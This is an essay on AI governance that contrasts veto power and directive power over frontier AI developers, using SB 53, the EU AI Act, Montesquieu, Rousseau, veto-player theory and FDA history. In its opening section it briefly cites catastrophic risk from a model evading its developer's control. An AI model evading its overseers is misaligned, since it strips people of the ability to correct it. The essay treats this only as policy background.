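# Veto power and directive power in the oversight of AI development

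## The two powers defined

Proposals for making advanced artificial intelligence safer often include an authority with power over the companies that build it, and this power can be of two kinds. Veto power, also called blocking power or gatekeeping power, lets the authority stop a training run or deployment that someone else proposes, but nothing more. Directive power lets it order a developer to do something the developer has not proposed, such as adding a safeguard or building a system for the army. One office can hold both powers under one statute, and the word "oversight" covers both, but they differ in the outcomes they let the holder bring about.

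### Models, training runs and overseers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws need a more precise definition, and some base it on the amount of computation used in training. Under California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. In a training run, large numbers of chips perform these operations over weeks or months, adjusting the model's numerical parameters (its weights) to improve its outputs. A run is expensive and has a starting date, so an authority can forbid it before it begins.

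A developer can use a model internally or release it to others. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, for uses that include the company's own AI research, and some never to be released. External deployment, or release, gives customers or the public access. The California law uses "deploy" only for making a model available to third parties. It has a separate requirement for internal use, under which a large developer must assess the catastrophic risk and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. An authority with power to stop "deployment" in the Californian sense could not stop a company from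 using its own model internally, however dangerous the model was, but an authority with a veto over training runs could have intervened earlier.

The overseer might be a regulator, such as the European Union's AI Office. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can demand information from the providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself, and providers who refuse face fines. A ministry could do the same work under a politician's orders. A government could go further and run development itself, which *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) examines for the United States. Inside a company, the overseer is the board. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) cites boards' power to overrule executives as a parallel for the checks it proposes on AI, alongside independent bodies with subpoena power, and Stix and colleagues want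 a dedicated board to supervise internal deployment. States could also create an international body by treaty and give it any of these powers.

The harms they would guard against are severe. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident, for example by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction or by evading its developer's control. An authority that could reliably prevent such incidents would have to overrule some of the richest companies in the world, perhaps at short notice and on evidence that it could not publish. The same abilities would make the authority dangerous if the wrong people controlled it. If AI systems turn out as useful as their developers expect, whoever decides which systems exist and who may use them will also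 decide much else.

Leaving the companies alone does not remove this worry, since Stix and colleagues fear that power could also accumulate undetected inside a company. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that neither concentrated nor widely diffused access is automatically safe, because concentration could give a few organisations disproportionate authority, while diffusion raises doubts about whether anyone can monitor dangerous capabilities. It adds that concentration alone does not amount to catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail. This is a reason to state exactly what each power enables its holder to do.

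### Which outcomes each power can reach

Suppose a developer proposes a project *x*. If it does not go ahead, the developer does nothing, an outcome denoted 0. Let *F* be the set of everything the developer could feasibly do.

The holder of a veto can bring about only *x* or 0. A developer who expects a refusal may trim *x* before proposing it, but the developer makes that change, not the veto holder. The holder of full directive power can bring about any *y* in *F*, whether or not anyone has proposed it. Conditional approval, which is permission given only if the developer accepts the authority's terms, lies in between. The authority can bring about 0 by refusing, or any *y* in *F* that the developer prefers to 0, because the developer will accept those terms rather than get 0.

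An example with invented numbers shows how conditional approval falls between the two powers. A company wants to release a chatbot immediately, which it values at 10. Releasing it after six months of extra tests is worth 7 to the company, and selling it only to government agencies is worth 2. Converting it into a system for reading citizens' mail would bring in contracts but drive away so many staff and customers that the company values this option at −3. Shelving the product is worth 0. A veto holder can get either the immediate release or no release. An authority that grants conditional approval can also get the extra tests or the agency-only sale, but not the mail-reading system, because the company would rather shelve the product. An authority with directive power can get any of these outcomes.

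The middle position depends on how much the developer would lose from a refusal. If the company has borrowed heavily, so that shelving the product would leave it at −5, then −3 becomes the better choice, and the authority could obtain the mail-reading system without ordering it. The more a refusal would hurt the developer, the more outcomes an authority can reach through conditional approval, though how much of that range it actually obtains depends on bargaining.

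These definitions concern what a holder *could* bring about, so an authority that has approved every application for twenty years still has a veto. The usual vocabulary does not help much in telling the two powers apart. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) carefully distinguish oversight from control, but they adopt a description of control from the literature on company boards: "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action." That description is reasonable for their subject, the supervision of AI systems in use. But it combines the power to initiate action with the power to terminate it, and these most need separating when designing an authority, because a body can have the second without the first.

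### Three tests, and six hard cases

Real statutes do not come with outcome sets attached. Three questions do most of the sorting.

Veto power and directive power differ in who proposes the action. Under a veto, the developer draws up the project and the authority can only accept or reject it, which makes the developer what political scientists call the agenda setter. Under directive power, the authority writes the proposal itself.

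The default is what happens if the authority does nothing. Under directive power, the developer carries on with its own plans unless the authority orders otherwise. Under veto power, the default depends on the rule. If the developer needs a licence, the project is blocked until the authority grants one. If the authority instead has a fixed period to object, say thirty days, the project goes ahead unless it objects in that time. Both rules leave the same two possible outcomes, *x* and 0, but a licensing authority can stop a project by not acting on the application.

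One test of whether a power is a veto or a directive is whether the developer can comply by doing nothing. A company can comply fully with a veto by shelving its project, but not with an order to build something. When this test disagrees with the others, it should usually decide, because a duty that inaction satisfies cannot force a company's engineers to work on something.

The table applies the questions to six powers whose label is open to dispute.

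| Power | Who originates it | If the authority is silent | Can the developer comply by doing nothing? | Kind of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to keep a model running | Developer proposes to stop; authority refuses | Model goes offline | No | Directive |
| Recall of a released model | Authority, against the developer's release | Model stays available | Almost, if the developer hosts it; no, if others hold copies | Late veto, or directive |
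| Order to run a test | Authority | No test | Only if the test is a condition of going ahead | Directive, or conditional approval |
| Compulsory government access | Authority | No access | No | Directive |
| Allocation of chips | Developers apply | Usually no chips | Yes | Veto on each applicant; selection among them all |
| Pause for everyone | Authority | Projects go ahead | Yes | Veto |

The order to keep a model running is the most instructive of these because it looks like a veto. Suppose hospitals depend on a model, the developer proposes to withdraw it, and the government refuses. The refusal preserves the present state, but the company has to keep paying for electricity, staff and security. If it did nothing, the model would fail and the company would be in breach. So 0 has to stand for the developer's inaction, whatever the present state is. If 0 meant "the present state continues",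 the government would be choosing between *x* and 0 like any other veto holder.

Recall is the reverse case, because the order changes the present state yet comes close to a pure veto. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can switch off access, and the outcome is roughly what a refusal would have produced on the first day, though customers may by then have built their businesses on the model. If the developer has published the weights and thousands of people have copied them, no decision can restore the state before release. An order to track down the copies requires work that the developer never proposed and that may be impossible.

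An order to run a test can be a directive or a veto, depending on its legal form. "Test this model for its ability to design pathogens, and report by March" is a directive, and the company must act to comply. "Do not release this model until you have tested it" is a conditional veto, which the company can also satisfy by dropping the release. Drug regulators obtain clinical trials from manufacturers this way. The laboratory work might be identical under either order, but the choice matters when a company would rather abandon the model than pay for the test. It also matters when the company already uses the model internally, because a condition on release does not restrict that use.

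Compulsory access fails the third test because someone at the company has to provide it. Its purpose still has to be settled. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. A draft of the detailed rules, summarised in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, listed model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model among the things to which a decision could require access. The first recital of the implementing regulation published by EUR-Lex refers to models "subject to such evaluations", so the purpose of the access is inspection. A government that demanded the same weights to run the model for its own ends would be exercising a very different power through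 the same technical arrangements.

Judging each refusal separately understates the power that comes from controlling chips. Suppose that developers must apply to an authority for the hardware that training requires. Each refusal looks like a veto, because the developer made the proposal and can comply by doing nothing. But if there are three developers with one project each, an authority that must treat them alike can reach only two outcomes, in which all of them proceed or none does. An authority that may decide separately for each can reach eight, and in three of those a single company proceeds alone. A refusal aimed at one developer while others in the same position may proceed is a selective veto, and a series of these amounts to choosing who leads the industry. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes the extreme version, in which a government project monopolises the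 necessary computing resources and so creates a de facto ban on frontier training anywhere else. Even this falls short of full command, because the authority can pick among the proposals in front of it but cannot make the favoured company build something it does not want to build.

A pause for everyone fails the test of origin because the authority starts it. It still counts as veto power because the authority refuses every proposal of a certain type in advance, each developer ends up at 0, and each complies by not training. The classification would change if the authority used the pause to assign tasks, such as by requiring the idle engineers to do safety research that it chooses.

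### Directing precautions and directing purposes

Directive power covers two very different kinds of orders. Directing precautions means ordering safety measures such as tests, containment or repairs. Directing purposes means dictating what a system is built to do and who may use it.

Article 93 contains an example of the former. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" at Union level, the European Commission may request mitigation measures. For example, if the evaluators found that a model gave usable help with a biological weapon, the Commission could ask the provider to strengthen the model's safeguards. The provider would have to do something it had not proposed, but it would keep its product and its customers. An example of the latter would be a ministry ordering the company to build the mail-reading system described above and supply it only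 to the ministry.

The two orders may cost the company the same amount of money, but they differ in how far an outsider can check them and in who gains from them. An order for a precaution names a hazard, so a court or a rival expert can ask whether the hazard exists and whether the measure reduces it. When the hazard is gone, the order is no longer justified. An order about purposes can't be checked in a comparable way, because the reason for it is that the authority wants it. A stronger safeguard against weapons gives the official who ordered it no new capacity, whereas the mail-reading system does, and it gives more the better it works. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* considers harm in cases where "the technology behaves as its operators intend". The mail-reading system is one of these cases, because it could pass every safety test and still be used to crush the opposition.

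The boundary between the two powers is not sharp. "The model must refuse to explain how to culture a pathogen" and "the model must refuse to discuss the minister's finances" have the same grammar and need the same engineering, and an authority that wanted the second could describe it as a precaution against disorder. Orders about who may use a model are even harder to classify. Restricting a system with strong hacking abilities to vetted security firms has an obvious protective reason, but under the definition it still counts as directing the system's purposes. It should count because, whatever its motive, the authority is giving an advantage to the users it selects.

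### Older statements of the distinction

Montesquieu distinguished the power to command from the power to block in 1748, in his description of the English constitution in *The Spirit of the Laws* (Book XI, chapter 6). He called them the *faculté de statuer* (power of ordaining) and the *faculté d'empêcher* (power of preventing). The older English translation published by Teaching American History uses "resolving" and "rejecting". Resolving means ordaining by one's own authority or amending "what has been ordained by others", and rejecting means annulling a resolution made by someone else, as the tribunes could at Rome. Someone who can reject a resolution may also approve it, but his approval only means that he does not intend to use his power to reject.

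Montesquieu classes amendment with the power to ordain. On his account, a body that can require changes to a proposal holds directive power, even if somebody else wrote the first draft. Conditional approval is therefore also directive, to the extent that the authority can impose its terms. This classification is stricter than most modern regulators would accept for themselves.

Montesquieu used the distinction to decide which power each party should have. Hereditary nobles might be tempted to follow their own interest on matters such as taxes, so on those matters they should only have the power to reject. The monarch needs the same power to defend his office against the legislature, but if he could also ordain laws, liberty would be lost. The principle is to give a party with its own interests enough power to protect something but not enough to obtain something. Montesquieu did not favour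 vetoes everywhere, though. He thought the power of the Roman tribunes was faulty because it stopped the execution of laws as well as their making, which caused "infinite mischiefs". He also granted that powers which check one another tend towards inaction until events force them to move together.

French jurists later argued over whether giving assent is the same as not refusing it, a dispute that *La doctrine publiciste française et la faculté d'empêcher* recounts. Raymond Carré de Malberg held that a head of state whose assent a law requires takes part in legislating, while one who has only a veto merely resists. He had in mind the French constitution of 1791, under which a persistent legislature could eventually enact a law over the king's refusal. Charles Eisenmann replied that to approve means not to prevent, so the right to approve amounts to exactly the right to refuse that it implies.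 Eisenmann is correct about the outcomes each power can produce, provided that the refusal is final, but he leaves out the case in which the king never answers. A law that needs assent then fails, while one that is merely open to veto passes. A licence differs from a right to object in the same way. The 1791 constitution also shows that a power to prevent can be temporary. An authority that can only delay a training run for six months holds a weaker veto than one that can forbid it.

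In Book IV, chapter 5 of *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau gave the name "tribunate" to a special magistracy that stands outside the other powers and guards the laws. He held that it should have no share in legislative or executive power, and that this makes it stronger: "ne pouvant rien faire il peut tout empêcher," or, in Standard Ebooks' *The Tribunate*, "while it can do nothing, it can prevent anything from being done." A veto is therefore less modest than it may seem. A body that can stop one project chooses between two outcomes, but if it can stop every project, it can halt a whole industry, and nobody can lightly offend it.

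Rousseau also described how such a body goes wrong. It becomes a tyranny when it usurps the executive power that it should only restrain, and he thought the Roman tribunes had gradually done so. His remedy, which he believed no government had tried, was to suspend the tribunate at fixed intervals, so that each newly restored magistrate would start with the power the law allows and not with the power his predecessor had accumulated. His evidence is a handful of ancient episodes and the Venetian Council of Ten, each covered in a sentence or two, which is too little to convince a historian that he had the causes right. But he describes the danger exactly, since the trouble came from the powers the tribunes had added to their lawful veto.

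Economists studying companies arrived at a similar division. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) break a decision into four steps, which are initiation (proposing ways to use resources), ratification (choosing which proposals to carry out), implementation (carrying them out) and monitoring (measuring how the people who decide have performed and rewarding them accordingly). They call initiation and implementation decision management, and ratification and monitoring decision control. They hypothesise that an organisation whose managers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions will separate management from control, so that nobody has exclusive rights over both for the same decision. In a small firm run by its owner, the two can safely stay together because the owner pays for the mistakes.

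In these terms, a veto over a training run is ratification, and directive power is initiation by someone outside the firm. Fama and Jensen argue that the people who have the knowledge a good proposal requires should do the proposing, because much of that knowledge is detailed and hard to pass on. That seems right for AI, where a company's engineers know far more about a half-trained model than any official can, and it is a reason to leave initiation with the company. The rest of the theory transfers less well. It explains which private organisations survive when customers can go elsewhere, and it covers only voluntary contracts. A badly designed regulator has no competitor to drive it out, and the people a catastrophe would harm have not agreed to any contract.

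A veto holder also needs to monitor developers, because it cannot choose sensibly between *x* and 0 without knowing what *x* is, and developers have reasons not to disclose it. Lawfare makes this point about the EU's AI Office, which cannot judge whether providers meet their obligations without reliable information about what their models can do and how they trained them. An authority that can compel developers to provide such information is already directing a small precaution, because they cannot comply by staying silent. Few workable authorities will therefore have strictly veto power "and nothing more", since most will need at least the power to make developers answer questions.

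## What veto-player theory says about blocking power

The definitions so far establish which outcomes a veto holder could bring about. The outcome it gets depends on what each party wants, who writes the proposal, and what happens if the parties fail to agree. Political scientists developed veto-player theory to study these factors when comparing governments, and much of it applies to a regulator with a veto over AI projects.

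### Veto players and the win set

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defined a veto player as a person or collective body that must agree before the status quo can change. Constitutions create some veto players, such as a president or a second chamber, and politics creates others, such as each party in a coalition government.

The theory treats policies as points on a line or in a space with more dimensions. Each player has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it. In two dimensions, a circle centered on a player's ideal point and passing through the status quo encloses every policy the player prefers to the status quo. The win set is the area where all the veto players' circles overlap, and it contains every policy that could replace the status quo. If the circles do not overlap, the status quo cannot change. In *Veto Players*, the book-length version of the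 theory, Tsebelis (2002) concedes that "winset of the default outcome" would be a more accurate name, because the status quo is usually, but not always, what results when no proposal passes.

Adding a veto player can shrink the win set but never enlarge it, because the win set is the overlap of all the players' circles. The overlap also tends to be smaller when the players' ideal points are farther apart. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, illustrates the effect of the number of veto players with the European Union. Legislation moved slowly while every government had a veto in the Council of Ministers. The Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting, hundreds of laws followed, and Europe completed its single market within five years.

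When the ideal policies of three veto players lie on a line, the middle player's veto makes no difference, because that player prefers any change that both outer players prefer to the default. A player prefers a new policy to the default if its ideal is on the new policy's side of the midpoint between the two policies. If both outer players' ideals are on that side, the middle player's is too. Tsebelis calls this the absorption rule. His example is the French president's power to refuse to sign ordinances. It changed nothing when the president came from the parliamentary majority, but President Mitterrand used it to force a right-wing majority to pass the same measures as laws. Likewise, a country that gives two AI agencies a veto each but staffs them with people of the same outlook has, in effect, one veto.

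### A worked example

Suppose the options for releasing a model lie on a line from 0 (no release) to 10 (unrestricted release). The default is 2, which might be a closed trial with a few hospitals that continues if the parties agree on nothing else. The developer's inaction, which was 0 in the earlier notation, is 2 here because it leaves the trial running. The developer's ideal is 9 and the regulator's is 5. Each prefers outcomes nearer its ideal and accepts a proposal when indifferent.

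Suppose first that the developer proposes and the regulator can only block. The default is 3 below the regulator's ideal, so the regulator will accept a proposal as high as 8, which is 3 above its ideal. The developer would like 9, but it proposes 8 and the regulator accepts. In general, a regulator with ideal *r* that faces a lower default *q* accepts everything from *q* to 2*r* − *q*, and a developer whose ideal is above that range proposes 2*r* − *q*.

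If the regulator proposes and the developer can only refuse, the regulator proposes 5. The developer prefers 5 to 2, so it accepts. Both parties have to agree under either rule and their preferences haven't changed, but the outcome differs by 3 points because a different party wrote the proposal.

In the first case, the veto stopped the developer from releasing at 9, which is 4 away from the regulator's ideal. But the agreement at 8 is still 3 away from that ideal, the same distance as the default, while the developer went from 7 away from its own ideal to 1. The developer, as proposer, therefore got the whole gain from the agreement. A veto protects its holder from anything worse than the default, but the holder does better than the default only if the developer's ideal lies well inside the acceptable range. For example, a developer whose ideal was 6 would have proposed 6 unprompted.

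A second veto holder with an ideal of 4 would accept nothing above 6, so the developer's best proposal would fall from 8 to 6. The outcome would then be only 1 away from the original regulator's ideal of 5, although that regulator's own powers would not have changed. Because 5 lies between 4 and 9, the absorption rule would apply to the original regulator, and a government could close it down without changing the result. The same would be true of a third body with an ideal of 7. A body with an ideal of 1 would keep the outcome at 2, because it already thinks the trial goes too far.

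The voting rule inside a regulator can have a similar effect. Suppose a commission has five members with ideals of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. If a simple majority decides, the developer needs the member at 5 and can get 8. If four votes are needed, it needs the member at 4 and can get only 6. If the vote must be unanimous, it needs the member at 3 and can get only 4. Tsebelis reaches the same conclusion for legislatures, where a higher threshold shrinks the win set and may empty it.

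Finally, suppose that the default is 9, because the model is on the market with hardly any restrictions. The regulator still wants 5, but the developer has what it wants and will propose no change, so the power to veto changes is useless. The right to make proposals would not help either, since the developer would refuse them all, so only an order can move the outcome. The table repeats the exercise for other defaults.

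| Default | Developer proposes, regulator may block | Regulator proposes, developer may refuse | Regulator can give orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 5 |

The veto helps the regulator most when the default is the regulator's own ideal, and helps little when the default is at either end of the scale. A default of no release at all, shown in the first row, weakens a moderate regulator even though it looks like the strictest possible regime. The regulator here also values what the model can do, so it finds a total ban even worse than a release at 9 and accepts the developer's favourite plan. The same default strengthens a cautious regulator: one that cared mostly about preventing harm, with an ideal of 2, would accept nothing above 4.

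### The proposer's advantage

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, had already explained why a bad default helps the proposer. They studied towns where an official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget and residents vote on it. The official wants the largest budget that will pass. If the vote fails, spending falls to a level that the law sets in advance and the official cannot change. Romer and Rosenthal proved that when this level is below what the median voter wants, lowering it never reduces the budget that voters approve and may raise it, because voters will accept a more expensive school if the alternative is a closed one.

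Romer and Rosenthal also describe a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more the department can persuade voters to spend on the new one. If a new bridge was worth building at all, cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same one whatever the state of the old bridge. They also doubted a reform then before the US Congress, which would have made federal programmes start again from zero every five years. Its supporters hoped to cut waste, but for programmes that nobody wanted to lose, the threat of zero funding might instead have let agencies ask for more.

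Oregon later provided something close to an experiment. Before 1987, school districts whose budget proposals failed often had to fall back on a very small budget or none. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed them at least the previous year's spending, not adjusted for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative. This is good evidence because the law changed the default but left officials in control of the proposal. However, it comes from residents voting on school budgets in one state, and may not apply to a regulator with expert staff.

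The mechanism should still worry anyone who writes AI licences that lapse unless the authority renews them. If hospitals have come to rely on the model, a lapse would be a disaster for the regulator too, so the developer can ask for much wider permission in the renewal than it could have obtained at the start. The regulator would have a stronger position under a seemingly more lenient rule that continued the old licence on its old terms.

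Proposers hold this advantage in national politics too. In the United States, Congress writes the bills and the president accepts or vetoes them, so Tsebelis considers Congress the stronger of the two on legislation, despite the term "presidential system". As a sign of this, he points to presidents' repeated requests for a line-item veto, which would let them strike out parts of a bill and keep the rest. In his 2002 book, he traces the idea back to the Roman historian Livy, who wrote that the tribunes' power was "shattering itself by their own veto" while the other party held the executive. Rousseau admired a tribunate that could prevent everything, but Livy's plebeians had such officials and still wanted a share of the power to act.

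The proposer's advantage shrinks as the win set shrinks. After the example added a second veto holder, the developer could choose only among outcomes from 2 to 6. If no change is possible, it does not matter who proposes. Several vetoes can therefore restrain a developer that one veto leaves almost free, but they can also stop some releases that nearly everyone would have welcomed.

### Keeping a proposal off the agenda and rejecting it

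"Gatekeeping" has a narrower meaning in legislative theory than the one used so far. Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel use it only for the right to act first and enforce the status quo before anyone else can propose a change. A legislative committee would have this right if it could permanently keep a subject from being considered. A veto holder instead acts last, on a finished proposal.

The outcome also depends on when the regulator acts. Suppose the default is still 2, but the regulator has only a gatekeeping right, meaning that it decides whether release can be considered at all. If it allows consideration, it has no further say, and the developer releases at 9. That is 4 away from the regulator's ideal, while the default is 3 away, so the regulator blocks consideration and the outcome is 2. With a veto at the end, the outcome was 8, which is also 3 away from the regulator's ideal but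 much better for the developer. Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel conclude more generally that gatekeeping is inferior to giving the same actor a veto, in the sense that the veto can make someone better off and nobody worse off. Their survey of governmental institutions also suggested that written gatekeeping rights are rare or nonexistent, although political scientists often include them in their models.

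A veto over training runs can resemble gatekeeping in this sense. Before a run, nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do or how the developer will want to release it. An authority that can veto only the run has to judge it by the release it fears, so it will refuse runs that could have led to acceptable products. If it can also veto the release, it can let more training go ahead. This argument holds only to the extent that the danger comes from release rather than internal use.

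Blocking power also depends on whether others can get around it. Shepsle and Weingast, in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, pointed out that legislative committees cannot owe their influence simply to their rights to block and to propose, because other members can force a bill out of committee with a discharge petition and can amend what the committee sends them. Similarly, a developer can get around one country's veto if it can move its training to another country.

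### Why gridlock makes agencies independent

When many veto players must agree to change a law, they will also find it hard to agree on correcting an agency or court that interprets the law in an unexpected way. Tsebelis argues that this gives courts and bureaucracies more freedom.

Suppose the legislature's ideal on the release scale is 3, the president's is 7, and amending the AI statute requires both to agree. If a regulator reads the statute as permitting releases up to 4, or up to 6, any amendment would make either the legislature or the president worse off, and that one will refuse it. Every reading between 3 and 7 is therefore safe from amendment. If a single party held both offices and its ideal were 5, it could amend the statute to correct any reading other than 5.

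Tsebelis applies this to the US Supreme Court, which decided on school desegregation and reproductive rights while the elected branches found it hard to act. He also applies it to the European Court of Justice, which advanced integration while the Council of Ministers needed unanimity and whose role declined once the Council could pass laws by qualified majority. For agencies, he cites Susanne Lohmann's finding that the German central bank was more independent when opposing majorities controlled the two chambers of parliament. He acknowledges in the later book that the evidence on agencies is thinner than that on judges. However, politicians who expect to lose control of an agency have a reason to limit its discretion in advance, and Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell argued that American agencies have less autonomy than British ones because American statutes are so detailed. Tsebelis replies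 that veto players who disagree enough will end up with a vague law.

Applying this finding about central banks to an AI regulator is an inference, but a fairly direct one. Where the legislature is divided, a regulator could resist a minister or a company that wanted it to approve a dangerous model, since neither could easily get the statute changed. The same division would protect a regulator that exceeded its powers. If the law allowed it only to approve or reject models, it might start attaching conditions to its approvals, and politicians who objected would need the votes of those who liked the conditions. The theory similarly explains how the tribunes Rousseau complained about could add to their lawful veto, since those who wanted to stop them could not get enough agreement to do it.

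Other controls on the agency weaken this independence. Courts can annul an agency's reading of its statute. A president who may dismiss the agency's head can influence it without amending the statute, so the regulator's freedom then depends far more on the president's views than on the number of veto players.

### How well the theory fits AI

Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, reviewed the empirical work on veto players and found the basic idea, that people with a veto will use it to protect their interests, almost too plausible. It is harder to establish who has an effective veto and what they want, and scholars often infer this from the same behaviour they are trying to explain. When a powerful British government made concessions on pension reform, one author kept the case consistent with the theory by splitting the cabinet into several veto players. An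 observer of AI policy could similarly explain any release that a company abandoned by identifying a veto player on the company's board or in the ministry after the fact.

The statistical support for the theory is weaker than it looks. Tsebelis found that governments with more distant coalition partners passed fewer important labour laws. Ganghof notes that the most divided government passed only about one law fewer than a single-party government, and that the result is no longer significant without four unusual governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. The test used a rough left-right score to measure what parties wanted, and Ganghof suspects that if it had failed, researchers would have blamed the score and kept the theory. He concludes that the theory may be "a very coherent theoretical framework rather than an empirically testable theory". That seems fair. The example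 on the line can therefore show which features of an institution matter and in which direction, but it can't be expected to predict an exact number, such as the 8, for a real regulator.

One of Ganghof's amendments applies to regulators almost without change. Tsebelis assumes that a veto holder accepts any improvement on the default, however small. Ganghof notes that opposition parties often refuse small improvements because voters would credit the government. He measures this with a "sacrifice ratio", the distance from a player's ideal to the worst policy it will accept, divided by the distance from its ideal to the default. In the example, the regulator's ratio is 1, and it accepts up to 8. With a ratio of 0.6, it would accept only 1.8 beyond its ideal, so the developer would have to propose 6.8. Officials would behave this way if they expected more blame for an accident they approved than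 for a benefit they delayed. The ratio can also exceed 1. A regulator whose minister wants to announce a national success might accept 8.6, even though by its own standards refusing would be better.

Ganghof's work on German taxation also casts some doubt on absorption. Parties and constitutional judges there agreed that different types of income deserve equal treatment. But the parties also had to raise revenue and win elections, so they kept passing unequal taxes, and the court became a real veto player. An AI regulator who shares the goals of the government that appointed it may become a real veto player too, because the regulator has to defend each decision on evidence and the government does not.

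The theory is also difficult to apply to products because it was developed for laws. A law binds everyone and stays in force until someone changes it, but a licence concerns one product, and a developer whose application fails can return with another. Romer and Rosenthal considered a single vote, whereas a regulator that will deal with the same developer many times has a reason to refuse a proposal at 8 so that the next one is lower. If the regulator may also say what it would accept, its refusals start to work like orders. The line is also an idealisation, since some release decisions have no intermediate options. A developer either publishes a model's weights or does not. If the only options are 2 and 9, the regulator refuses and the outcome stays at 2, although both sides would prefer 5. Regulators also make mistakes about whether a model is dangerous, which an ideal point cannot represent.

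The model's least realistic assumption is that everyone knows what everyone else wants. Rosenthal (2012) himself writes in *The Setter Model* that the model places "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Uncertainty can help either side. If the developer thinks the regulator's ideal is equally likely to be 4 or 5, a proposal of 8 fails half the time and leaves the developer 4 away from its own ideal on average. A proposal of 6 always passes and leaves it 3 away. If the developer's losses grow in proportion to distance, it will therefore propose 6, and a regulator whose ideal is really 5 does much better than before.

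The regulator's ignorance is more dangerous. A skilled proposer leaves the regulator exactly indifferent between accepting and refusing, so the regulator has no margin for error. If the developer describes a release as 8 and it turns out to be 9, the regulator would have done better to refuse. Lupia (1992) modeled referendums with voters in this position, who know more about the status quo than about the proposal and are unsure what the proposer wants. The model allows for credible endorsements by others, which an independent evaluator could provide for an AI regulator.

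Preferences can also change, sometimes for everyone at once. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, left-wing governments in Australia and New Zealand cut theirs too, although they did not favour lower taxes for the rich in principle. Ganghof argues that the shock changed what finance ministers believed about the effects of taxes, and he found that the number of veto players then mattered little. A serious accident with an AI system might change beliefs in the same way, and five bodies that had used their vetoes to block every new restriction for years could then approve one within weeks.

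Last, progress in AI moves the default. A regulator cares how widely people can obtain a dangerous ability, and refusing one developer does not hold that constant, because a rival may release a similar model or someone may publish the weights of one. In the table, a drift from 2 to 4 helps the regulator, because refusing now leaves it closer to the 5 it prefers, so the developer has to settle for 6. Drift past 5 hurts the regulator. If the default reaches 7 while the application is under review, the regulator can still prevent a move to 8, but it cannot get back to 5 by refusing applications.

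## What drug approval shows about a gatekeeper's power

Veto-player theory can show which features of a veto matter, but not how a real agency uses one over decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to keep new medicines off the market since 1938, and scholars have studied it closely. In *Reputation and Power*, a history of the agency, Carpenter (2010) attributes its influence mainly to its reputation for competence and vigilance, which helped it regulate a rich industry and resist attempts to curb its authority.

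### Three powers in one agency

In an interview about his book, Daniel Carpenter divides the FDA's power into three kinds (*Science and Politics at the FDA*, Pharmaceutical Executive, 2010). Directive power is the ability to order companies to do things, such as accept inspections or meet manufacturing standards. Gatekeeping power comes from the ability to veto a new drug. Conceptual power is the ability to shape the vocabulary, methods and tools of medicine. For example, FDA officials established the three phases of clinical trials and the rules of bioequivalence, which determine whether a generic drug acts in the body like the original.

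Directive power in this sense is slightly broader than the power to order something that a company has not proposed. Henry Miller, a former FDA official, includes orders to refrain from doing something, which are really vetoes, in *Drug Kingpin*, his review of the book for Issues in Science and Technology. A former FDA employee who reviewed the book for Asterisk gives the example of recalls, which are also close to vetoes. The rest of the FDA's directive power is mostly over precautions, such as how a company keeps its factory clean. The FDA cannot choose which diseases a company works on.

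No statute explicitly grants the FDA its conceptual power. That power depends on the agency's ability to refuse approval, because a company can ignore a professor's opinion about what counts as evidence but not that of the office that will judge its application. Some companies had begun to use randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides which patients receive the drug, before 1962. According to the Asterisk reviewer, the FDA's demand for rigorous evidence then made these trials standard. Regulators abroad copied the agency's methods, so it has influenced research even on drugs that no company submitted to it.

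### From a right to object to a duty to approve

In its first three decades the FDA could act against a bad drug only after it was on sale. In 1937 a company sold elixir of sulfanilamide without proper testing, and the poisonous mixture killed more than 100 people. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which made companies submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug. An application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless the agency objected, so a drug could go on sale without the agency's approval. The agency could extend this period to 180 days at most.

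In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had just joined the FDA, reviewed the application and thought the evidence of safety was poor. The company could sell the drug unless the FDA objected within sixty days, so she had to keep objecting. She repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, and each resubmission started a new sixty-day period. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962.

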